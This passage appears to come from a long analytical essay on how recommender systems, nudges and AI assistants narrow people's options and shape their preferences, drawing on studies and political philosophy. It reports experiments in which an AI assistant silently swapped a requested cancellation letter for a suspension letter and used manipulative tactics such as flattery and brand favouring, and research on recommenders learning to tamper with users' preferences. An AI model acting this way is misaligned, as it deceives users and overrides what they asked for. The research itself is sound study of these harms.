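Hardt and colleagues apply this to a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who used the scores that determine an advertisement's position to estimate how much position affects clicks. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance to a base of about 0.0233, an increase of 21 percent. As with the drugstore cue, the best guess about any one person is still that they won't click, which is right about 97 percent of the time in either slot.

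In the theory, outside options reduce this power because people do less to please a firm when they have a good alternative. For example, a video maker might make longer videos so that a platform will promote them. If promotion is worth 10 to her and her best alternative is worth 7, she will spend at most 3 on meeting the platform's demands. The general limit is

P ≤ 2LΔγ

where Δγ (delta gamma) is the surplus, here 3, and L is the most that behaviour can change for each unit of cost. The 2 is there because she may already have changed her videos in one direction to suit the current rules, and new rules could push her equally far in the other. If her alternative were also worth 10, the surplus would be zero and the platform would have no power over her.

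In the model, two interchangeable platforms have no power because video makers can switch to the one that demands less instead of changing. Each platform ends up with the lowest standard it can set without losing money. Personalisation helps a platform because a single standard mainly affects people who fall just short of it, while a platform that sets a separate standard for each person can get everyone to change as much as they are willing to.

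These results assume that people know what the firm is asking of them and weigh whether it is worth accepting. Page order often influences people who do neither. A rival service with a better layout gives Ana a reason to switch only if she realises that the layout affects what she watches. Competition may therefore protect people less from a biased ranking than from a price increase.

### Hiding an option

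Few people will see an item that is low enough on the page. Other options are hidden where people don't think to look. In one task in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, users had to turn off location sharing with a button in the "Privacy" settings. In another, the terms and conditions for a subscription contained a hidden clause about data sharing. Users could avoid it only by reading all the terms and then deciding not to subscribe.

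An assistant that writes for people can also replace one option with another. In one of Yang's groups, the assistant answered the request for a cancellation letter with a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't point out the difference. Of the 60 participants, 45 sent this letter, seven sent a cancellation letter and eight sent nothing. Participants could ask for changes, but they got a cancellation letter only if they said the letter should announce their exit. If they asked for a different tone, the assistant returned a tighter version of the same suspension letter.

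The assistant may not have tricked all 45. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment, and Yang can't tell whether they changed their minds before or after sending the letter. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. A forecaster who knew about the substitution and guessed that each participant would send the suspension letter would have been right 75 percent of the time. That is considerably better than in the groups where the assistant argued openly, but worse than in the group where it did as it was told.

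Warnings may help people choose options that have been hidden from them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that used several manipulative tactics. Two of these, favouring particular brands and quietly adding or changing content, fit the idea of narrowing options, though others, such as flattery and pretending to have feelings, do not. Unprotected participants followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. Warnings that appeared when a tactic was used cut this to 53.7 percent, but explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. Every group faced the tactics, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have followed the same recommendations from an honest AI.

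### When a default narrows options

Whether a default narrows options depends on why people stick with it. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) describes several reasons. An employee who knows little about pensions may treat the default contribution as expert advice. The default then changes the employee's beliefs but leaves their effective options the same. Another employee may want a different rate but keep putting off the paperwork. The default narrows this employee's effective options because the paperwork keeps them from switching.

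A nudge that depends on people not noticing their alternatives comes close to hiding those alternatives. Bovens writes that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark". His example is people who add an expensive radio when they buy a car, but would never buy the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. Similarly, students may be less likely to take the first dish in a cafeteria if they know the managers put it there to improve their diets.

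How hard it is to opt out matters too. In *Expanding the Nudge*, Grill (2014) imagines a mountain park with a safe path and a dangerous one with a better view. A ranger's hut can only be placed where it hides the safe path or where it blocks the dangerous one, which hikers can then reach only by a long detour. In a simplified version with 100 people, 89 avoid the danger when opting out is easy, and 99 avoid it when the safe choice is the default and opting out is hard. Many definitions of a nudge exclude the second arrangement because opting out takes significant time or effort. Both arrangements narrow people's effective options, but the second makes people more predictable, with the best guess right 99 percent of the time instead of 89.

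Sometimes a default only changes who has to make an extra effort. Grill describes an exercise machine with two settings that returns to one of them after each use. Whichever setting the employer picks as the default, people who prefer the other must switch it. Changing the default makes one setting easier to use and the other harder, which widens options for some employees and narrows them for others. In contrast, requiring a questionnaire before people can use the machine adds effort for everyone.

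The designer's intentions don't affect this classification. Grill quotes the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who objected in 2012 that nudges are manipulative partly because governments intend them to affect people's choices. Grill replies that there is nothing wrong with choosing a warning sign for a power station because it is the most likely to make people careful. Whoever is right about the ethics, a cafeteria that puts cake first because that's where the fridge fits will steer its customers as much as one that intends to.

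### When changing the menu changes the ranking

Grill argues that people often don't know what they want before they see their options, although we have assumed so far that they do. In his view, this is why nudges work, and adding or removing options can then shape people's preferences much as a nudge does. He calls this "jolting". In his example, a cafeteria serves six desserts, from A, the healthiest, to F, the least healthy.

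| Change | Dessert the customer takes | Grill's possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | F | |
| Display E more prominently | E | E attracts more attention |
| Add G, which is obviously even less healthy | D | G makes the customer think about health |
| Remove A and B | C | C is now the healthiest, but not too dull |
| Remove F | B | F no longer weakens the customer's willpower |

A customer with a fixed ranking wouldn't behave like this. Someone who takes F from the full menu likes it at least as much as A and B, so removing those two shouldn't change the choice. Adding G should matter only if the customer wants G. The example is invented, but Grill notes that psychologists have shown the basic effect in real people, who may prefer A to B when those are the only options and B to A when C is also available.

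This makes it harder to tell the two routes apart by looking at what the influencer did. The cafeteria manager who removes A and B has changed the option set, so the technique counts as narrowing options, even if it works by changing how the customer compares what is left. As with Ana and Ben, whether it has also changed the customer's preferences depends on what the customer chooses once the full menu returns. Bovens makes the same point about nudges. A student who goes back to ice cream when the layout changes hasn't come to prefer the healthy snack.

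## How preferences are narrowed: exposure, reinforcement and persuasion

The student will keep choosing the healthy snack after the ice cream returns to its old place only if the student's ranking of the two changes. Someone who wants to change it can show the student the snack repeatedly, offer a reward for choosing it, get the student to choose it once in the hope that the student will come to like it, or argue that health matters more than taste. Companies with recommender systems can combine several of these methods and repeat them hundreds of times a day.

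### Exposure and reward

People often like a song more on the fifth hearing than on the first, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Someone who controls what people come across can use this effect to change their preferences without making an argument. Exposure can also change beliefs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites evidence that people find a fake news story more accurate if they have seen it before. These readers may click on more such stories later, even though they care about accuracy as much as before.

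Rewards work differently because they come after the action. A person posts a photo, gets many likes and posts more often. If the likes are unpredictable, the person will usually keep posting for longer after the likes stop, because a few posts without any seem normal. This makes behaviour easier to predict, but as with Zuboff's examples of conditioning, the behaviour may be only a habit rather than a changed preference.

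*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review and theory of how preferences change, cites research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers. The same schedule of social media likes will therefore probably shape a 15-year-old's preferences more than a 50-year-old's.

### Choosing first and liking later

After people choose between two things, they often rate the one they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Psychologists first explained this as a way to reduce the discomfort of having given something up. According to Kanwal and Tran, later research found that it happens mostly when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Someone trying to get people to like documentaries is therefore more likely to succeed with a person who has never thought much about them than with a person who hates them.

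This effect is easy to overestimate. Suppose Maya rates two films 6 out of 10, picks one and rates it 7 a week later. Her first ratings were rough, so she may have liked that film slightly more all along. Researchers can check by asking a second group to rate the films twice before choosing. If the gap between the films' ratings grows just as much in that group, the choice only revealed an existing preference.

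Kanwal and Tran also cite research on sunk costs as evidence that actions change preferences. This research shows that people who have invested in a failing project tend to persist with it. But someone who keeps watching a dull series after thirty episodes may like it no more than before and simply hate to waste the effort. A forecaster could still predict that they will watch the next episode.

### Persuasion aimed at values

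Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and achievement. Much persuasion does not change the values. An advertiser can tell runners that a shoe is lighter, which gives them information, or that serious runners wear it, which appeals to an identity they already have. Persuading a runner to care less about winning and more about health does change a value, and the runner may then choose different shoes, races and meals.

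A change in values therefore affects many choices but rarely determines any one of them. If Maya comes to value thrift, a forecaster can predict many of her purchases a little better but still won't know which film she will watch. Values also change slowly. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones.

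People can also change their answers without changing their values. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. This makes persuasion difficult to measure with a single survey. Similarly, in Yang's investment letter experiment, the assistant's doubts may have changed participants' beliefs about the startup, their attitude to risk or only their willingness to keep arguing.

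### The loop between a recommender and its users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms chooses what to show. The platform's software narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates and scores each one by how long the user will probably watch it and whether they will like or share it. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone and updates its profile of the user according to which ones they watch and which they swipe past. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

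If watching also changes what the user likes, the user's tastes will have shifted slightly by each update. Suppose that, choosing between equal numbers of crime films and documentaries, one viewer would pick crime on 55 percent of evenings and another on 45 percent. Each week a service fills 80 percent of each viewer's page with the genre that viewer prefers, and the viewer's taste moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards that mix. After ten weeks, the first viewer would choose crime 71 percent of the time and the second 29 percent. The service could then predict each viewer's choice correctly 71 percent of the time, up from 55 percent, although it only showed them more of what they already preferred.

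How far tastes move depends on how one-sided the page is. If the service gave the favourite genre only 60 percent of the places, neither viewer would ever choose it more than 60 percent of the time. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their recommender treats tastes as fixed, although it draws users towards the items it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what users like, but it can polarise them if it rarely recommends anything but its current best guess.

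Lankireddy and colleagues also review earlier models. In one, less random recommendations made the algorithm more effective and users' opinions more extreme. In another, engagement rose while preferences became less diverse. The researchers who built these models all assumed that recommendations can change what users think or like, so their results show what would happen if that were true, but not how much real people change.

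### A simulation of shifting preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating from data how recommendations change people's preferences, so that a company could forecast a new recommender's effects before releasing it. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because no one can observe a real person's true preferences to check the forecast.

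In the simulation, each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The chance that a user chooses a given item is proportional to

(share of the item in the selection) × e^(β × engagement value)

where β (beta) sets how consistently the user follows their preference. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on what the user likes. It peaks at 1 for users who prefer items at 80 degrees and at 4 for users who prefer items at 270 degrees. Suppose half the items on offer match the user's preference and half are at right angles to it. A user at 80 degrees picks a matching item 73 percent of the time, and a user at 270 degrees does so 98 percent of the time. Users at 270 degrees are therefore easier to predict, and they also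 produce more engagement because they rarely pick something they don't like.

Users expect future selections to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they then tend to adopt preferences that will make those selections more enjoyable. When they consider a new preference, 90 percent of its score comes from how much they would enjoy future items by their current standards, and 10 percent from how much they would enjoy them by the new ones. A recommender can change such users' preferences by filling the page with one kind of item.

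Carroll and colleagues did not give their forecasting method these rules of change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 ten-step histories of what users were offered and what they chose. The network estimates a user's next preference, and training adjusts it so that its estimates make users' actual next choices more likely. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers use the network to generate a choice, add it to the history and repeat. The network's estimates were almost as good as those of a method that used the true rules. But the researchers had to supply the formula for how users choose, and nobody knows the correct formula for real people.

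A myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, pulled users who started near 130 degrees towards one spot. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction pulled them much more strongly, gathering them around 270 degrees, where they are most predictable. With random recommendations, these users' preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

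To judge whether a shift was worrying, Carroll and colleagues compared it with "safe shifts", meaning changes they were willing to trust. The distance between the two is

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u(safe)]

Here x is the item the user chose, u is the user's preference at that moment, and u(safe) is the preference they would have had under the safe shift. The dot stands for the engagement value, and the sum runs over all the user's choices. The sum measures how much less people would have enjoyed what they chose if the recommender hadn't changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues used two safe baselines: the user's initial preference, and the "natural" preference the user would have developed with random recommendations.

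Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by summing its engagement value under users' current, initial and natural preferences. They also trained "penalised" recommenders to maximise this sum instead of engagement alone.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
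| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its overall score was 35 percent worse than the myopic recommender's. The myopic recommender's score was 40 percent worse than that of penalised reinforcement learning. By their original standards, users of the unpenalised system got almost nothing out of what they chose. The order of the scores is more informative than the percentages, because scores can be negative and the percentages depend on where zero falls. Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system on the measure they used to score it, so it is unsurprising that it came first. The more interesting result is that its engagement was only slightly lower than the myopic system's, 5.28 against 5.71.

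The ranking was the same when the researchers used the neural network instead of the true rules. However, the network overestimated how well the unpenalised system would score. When they trained that system on the network's simulated choices, its predicted score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. A company that used such a forecast might choose the better of two recommenders and still underestimate how much the worse one would change people.

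The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to make people predictable by changing what they want, but not how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate preferences would lead to manipulation. The simulated users must also pick something from every selection, so they can't switch off the television as Ana and Ben could.

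The safe baselines are also debatable. Ashton and Franklin find penalising the wrong kind of shift promising, but object that this version ignores meta-preferences, such as wanting to learn to like opera. Someone with that wish would welcome a shift that random recommendations would never produce. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will flag some harmless changes, and don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

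### Why nobody has to intend it

Before Carroll and colleagues built their simulation, Krueger and colleagues had studied when a system acts on the incentive that worries Russell, the incentive to change its users. This incentive can exist without affecting the system's behaviour, for instance because the system never sees the later effects of what it shows. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can cause the system to start acting on it.

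They demonstrated this with a program that predicts two random numbers, each centred on zero. The best estimate of each number is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just above 0.5 for one number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but cuts the error on the other to zero, so the total falls to about 1.25.

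Ordinary training almost never led the program to guess high in order to make later rounds easier, because each adjustment reduced only the current error. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to guess high made their own later rounds easier, so they scored better and were copied more often. The researchers had changed only how they selected programs, not the goal. Managers who test several recommenders and keep the one with the best figures after three months may be selecting in much the same way.

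Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article always increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Selecting among copies made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user. The researchers tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the number-guessing test but not in the news simulation.

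Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, proposed a more precise test. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This separates a system that changes people as a side effect from one that has learned to benefit from changing them. The distinction matters because a recommender can shift people's preferences without planning ahead, as Carroll's myopic recommender did.

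Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Their "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. By design, seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own. The recommender first identified the user's side, then showed mostly opposing articles, and finally switched to articles from the user's own side. It did this with every type of user except the centrist.

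Showing the left-wing user a right-wing article loses the system 0.3 expected clicks on that recommendation. If 20 recommendations remain, the system still gains clicks overall as long as the article raises the chance of each later click by more than 1.5 percentage points. But this strategy depends on opposing articles making people more partisan, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one large field experiment in which contact with the other side increased polarisation and another in which it reduced it.

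### Changed, more alike or more predictable

Users in Carroll's simulation came to like similar things, while those in Kasirzadeh and Evans's moved towards opposite extremes, but both groups became easier to predict. People's preferences can also change without making them easier to predict, and people can become more alike and harder to predict. Suppose Carla chooses crime films on 70 percent of evenings and David on 30 percent, and both choose documentaries otherwise. If both shift to 50 percent, their preferences become the same, but each person's choice becomes harder to predict.

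| What happens | Carla chooses crime | David chooses crime | More alike? | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 70% | 30% | | 70% |
| They exchange tastes | 30% | 70% | No | 70% |
| They drift apart | 90% | 10% | No | 90% |
| They meet in the middle | 50% | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Both turn to crime | 90% | 90% | Yes | 90% |

Crime films make up half of their combined viewing in every row except the last, so an experimenter who compared only group averages would miss most of these changes. A measure of polarisation would detect the change if Carla and David drifted apart, but not if they exchanged tastes. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that find no effect, though large individual changes are unlikely to cancel out every time.

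### What happened to real users

Many of the experiments on real feeds have measured political attitudes rather than tastes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. They removed reshared posts for some users, showed others less content from like-minded sources and gave others a chronological feed. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

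Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why turning an algorithm off might reveal little about its influence. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Views didn't change detectably among people who switched the other way. Users had followed conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

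An effect of 0.12 is small for any one person. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the group that switched to the algorithm would be more conservative than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the switch had no effect. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

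Some of this shift was probably in beliefs rather than preferences. Participants' rankings of policy issues by importance are close to preferences, but their views on the investigations into Donald Trump also depended on what they thought had happened. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, an experiment with 1,500 people, changing how an algorithm sampled and ranked posts affected participants' beliefs.

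Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in 2024, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, so an algorithm that maximises engagement may not favour them over other political posts. But political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, and about a third of them were hostile.

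*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed-ranking algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Some of the algorithms promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. On average, the algorithms reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such algorithms, partly because the browser extension used in the study couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

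None of these three experiments was designed to test whether individuals became more predictable, and the results don't suggest that they generally did. In Gauthier's experiment, the algorithm raised the share of people with anti-Zelensky views from 33 to 41 percent among those who had started on the chronological feed. As with the drugstore cue, the best guess from these figures alone is still that any one person doesn't hold such views, but that guess is now right 59 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. The company might be able to make better guesses with its own data.

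Evidence about entertainment is harder to interpret, because a service can narrow what it recommends without narrowing what people want. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which a film recommender gave users a narrower range of suggestions over time. Those who followed the suggestions had a positive experience, as we would expect if the system had simply learned their tastes.

Luo and colleagues encountered the same problem in an experiment on the Chinese video platform. For a week in 2022, the platform made a random group of users more likely to see, between 1 and 5 a.m., short videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When these users responded to the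 reminders, the software detected their interest in celebrities and showed them more of this content.

On this account, the campaign revealed tastes that people already had. The size of the effect is surprising, though, because the platform boosted at most one reminder per user, and only 18 percent of the selected group saw any, compared with 2 percent of the others. Some users may also have come to like celebrity videos because the updated feed kept showing them. The platform could test this by later giving both groups the same feed with plenty of celebrity videos. The comparison group should take to the videos immediately if the tastes already existed, but start out less interested if the feed created them.

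## When restricted options change what people want

The Chinese video platform may have given some users a taste for celebrity videos by putting more of them in the feed. Taking options away can also change tastes. In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster (2016) uses the fable to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get.

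### The fox who doesn't mind

Elster criticises utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, these utilitarians would find no loss of welfare, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preferences don't easily justify keeping him away.

It is hard to judge a restriction by whether people mind it, because they may have grown used to it. Suppose a video service drops its documentaries, and a year later 90 percent of viewers say they don't miss them. If people get used to almost any loss, about as many would have said this even if the documentaries had been the best thing in the catalogue. The managers would therefore learn very little from the survey about whether the cut did harm. Some viewers might even consent to more cuts because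 they have adapted to this one.

Restricting Ana's menu could also change her preferences. We assumed her weights of 4:3:2:1 stayed the same while the documentary and the comedy were missing. Suppose instead she gradually loses interest in the missing films, until their weights fall by two-thirds. Nobody could tell from her choices while the menu was short, because the crime film and the musical would still have weights of 4 and 1. But when the full menu returned, she would choose the crime film 60 percent of the time instead of 40, and her entropy would be 1.6 bits instead of 1.85.

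People can also want something more because they can't have it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) notes that Elster also discusses these "counteradaptive" preferences. If the weights of the missing films had doubled, Ana would choose the crime film only 27 percent of the time after the full menu returned. A service can't assume a restriction will change people's tastes in the direction it wants.

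The fox may not have changed his preferences at all. "These grapes are sour" is a belief, and he may still like sweet grapes as much as ever. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, quoted at the head of Elster's chapter, similarly wrote that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had given up an illusion about desire instead of adopting one about the grapes. If a bunch fell to the ground, a fox who was only mistaken would want more after one taste, but a fox who had stopped caring about grapes might not bother to try them.

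### Adapting on purpose

People sometimes adapt deliberately. A runner with a permanent knee injury might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy, unlike the fox's reaction. According to Colburn, Elster observes that adaptive preferences tend to go further than the situation requires and usually involve thinking less of what is out of reach. People who plan their characters more often learn to think better of what they can have.

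These are only tendencies, and a firm line between adaptive and planned preferences is hard to find. Elster says that adaptation happens without a person's awareness, but Colburn replies that people form most preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food when they are hungry. Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wishes, and she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. A meta-preference has shaped what she wants, yet she hardly seems autonomous. Colburn instead proposes that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, which explains a preference only while the person is unaware of the influence.

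### Hobbes, Berlin and the prisoner

Political philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to define freedom. Thomas Hobbes held that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. His critic John Bramhall asked about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and doesn't know that someone has shut the court door. Hobbes replied that the door is no obstacle until the man wants to play.

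Isaiah Berlin made the distinction between negative and positive liberty famous in the 1950s. He thought it absurd to define freedom as only the absence of frustration, because a prisoner could then become free by ceasing to want to leave. He wrote, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free". He concluded that a person is free only if every relevant option is open to them, including those they don't choose.

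Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, puts the disagreement into a formula. Suppose a person is choosing between A and B. On Hobbes's view, the person is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

P(A)P(Int if A) + P(B)P(Int if B)

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and P(Int if A) is the probability that someone would interfere if they did. Let A be staying in a cell and B be leaving it. The guard would never stop the prisoner from staying and would always stop him from leaving. If he is equally likely to try either, the sum is

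0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

If he then stops wanting to leave, it becomes

1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

The sum would also have fallen to zero if the guard had left the door open and the prisoner had remained undecided. Hobbes's standard therefore gives the same result for a prisoner who has given up and one whose door is open. Berlin looks only at the probabilities of interference, which remain 0 for staying and 1 for leaving even after the prisoner gives up.

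The sum also shows why a guard might welcome the change. A forecaster tries to estimate P(A) and P(B). At first the guard has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the prisoner will try the door, and afterwards he has none. The lock already kept the prisoner inside, but only while it held. Once the prisoner no longer wants to leave, he would stay even if the guard forgot to lock the door.

Some philosophers accept that people become freer by desiring less, a conclusion Berlin found absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that defenders of positive liberty, which means having control over one's own life, can take this view. A perfectly contented slave would then be free. Stoics and Buddhist sages have recommended giving up desires for similar reasons. Berlin compared this to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. An outsider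 can also remove someone's desires, for example by brainwashing, and few people would call the result freedom.

John Christman's version of positive liberty avoids this by asking how people formed their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a woman who wants to follow her community's strict religious rules is free in this sense if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them rationally. She isn't free if her community produced the desire by indoctrination or deceit. The prisoner fails this test because he couldn't leave when he stopped wanting to. Some liberals deliberately avoid asking how desires were formed because they think respecting people means taking their choices at face value. This protects people from officials who claim to know their real wishes, but it also means accepting the prisoner's word that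 he is happy where he is.

### The doorkeeper's goodwill

Pettit argues that Berlin should have gone further. If a prisoner flatters the guard into opening every door, the prisoner is free by Berlin's standard. Pettit thinks it is as absurd to say that he can become free through flattery as to say that he can do so by giving up his wishes. The guard can still change his mind whenever he likes, without penalty.

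Pettit therefore asks what would happen if the doorkeeper turned hostile. Berlin wants the probability of interference to be low for both A and B. Pettit wants all four probabilities to be low: those for A and B when the doorkeeper is friendly, and those for A and B when he is hostile. The prisoner who flatters his guard fails to meet this standard because the probability that the guard would stop him from leaving is 0 while the guard is friendly but 1 if the guard turns hostile.

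In the republican view, freedom is the absence of domination, which means subjection to another person's will even if that person never interferes. Pettit's example of domination is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who depends on her husband's goodwill. Pettit's remedy is to give everyone legal protection for certain choices, backed by enough social and economic security that they don't have to please anyone to keep those choices.

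Dependence can make people predictable without anyone removing any of their options. An employee whose boss can dismiss staff at will may never ask for a day off in a busy month, even if the boss would have agreed. The employee still wants the day off but thinks asking is too risky. After some years, the employee may come to think that people who ask for time off are lazy, and then the boss's power will have affected the employee's preferences too.

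Jonah Goldwater defends the older liberal view that only interference makes people unfree. He argues that the republican examples of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. He also disputes the examples of interference that leaves people free, such as government regulation, which he says interferes with people but protects them from worse interference. This disagreement is about what to call unfreedom, so a forecaster would expect the same caution from the employee whichever side is right.

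### Power over what people come to want

Pettit's test concerns people's options, so someone who changes their wishes instead can pass it. Cara Addleman makes a related objection in an abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026*. The examples are women's preferences for sexual subordination under patriarchy and workers' consumerist preferences under capitalism. Addleman argues that republican theorists who refuse to define a good life can't recognise any injustice in such cases. Those who do define one can object that the preferences are bad for people, but Addleman thinks they can then no longer distinguish dominating people from harming them.

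Addleman proposes the idea of "second-order domination", which exists when some social groups have disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form. Addleman compares this to a benevolent monarch who stops citizens from dominating each other, but dominates them all by being the only one with the power to stop them. So the objection is to the power itself, even if it is used kindly.

The service changed Ben's tastes without changing his menu, so his case shows what this idea adds. Suppose a law stopped the service from removing films.

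| Situation | Hobbes's sum | Is every door open? | Would they stay open if the doorkeeper turned hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner who may want to leave | 0.5 | No | No |
| Prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave | 0 | No | No |
| Prisoner who has charmed the guard | 0 | Yes | No |
| Ben, with a legally protected menu | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Ben is free by all three standards, although the service greatly influenced what he wants. The concept of second-order domination would at least let us ask whether the service should have had so much influence, but it is hard to decide how much is disproportionate. Parents influence their children's tastes far more than their children influence theirs, and most people don't regard this as domination.

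Narrowing what people can read or watch can itself give someone this kind of power. At the same conference, Shira Ahissar argued that people use information to form their judgments, so we can't measure their freedom to choose it mainly by the judgments they already have. A feed that recommends more of the same may suit a reader's current tastes perfectly and still leave the reader less free. Ahissar suggests varying the information within each bundle a person can take in, instead of offering a choice between one-sided bundles. A reader with time for ten articles would do better with ten varied ones than with a choice between ten from the left and ten from the right.

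### Is adaptation the problem?

In all these arguments, adaptive preferences are suspicious, even though people adapt to their circumstances all the time. A student who fails to get into medical school may become a teacher and love it. Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. The teacher and the contented slave have both adapted, so if only the slave's contentment troubles us, the reason must be something else, most obviously the slavery itself.

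Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies with an account of what makes some of these preferences irrational. The fox's preference seems a good candidate, since he has no evidence that the grapes are sour, whereas the teacher needn't believe anything false about medicine. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one time in their life and good from the standpoint of another. At 18, the teacher might have been horrified by the thought of no longer wanting to be a doctor, but may be glad of it at 40.

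Dorsey argues convincingly that adapting is not wrong in itself. The argument is much weaker against Elster's point about what the fox's contentment can justify. The teacher's happiness is good, but it doesn't show that the medical school was right to reject the application, because the teacher might have adapted just as well to an unfair rejection.

### A fine that made parents later

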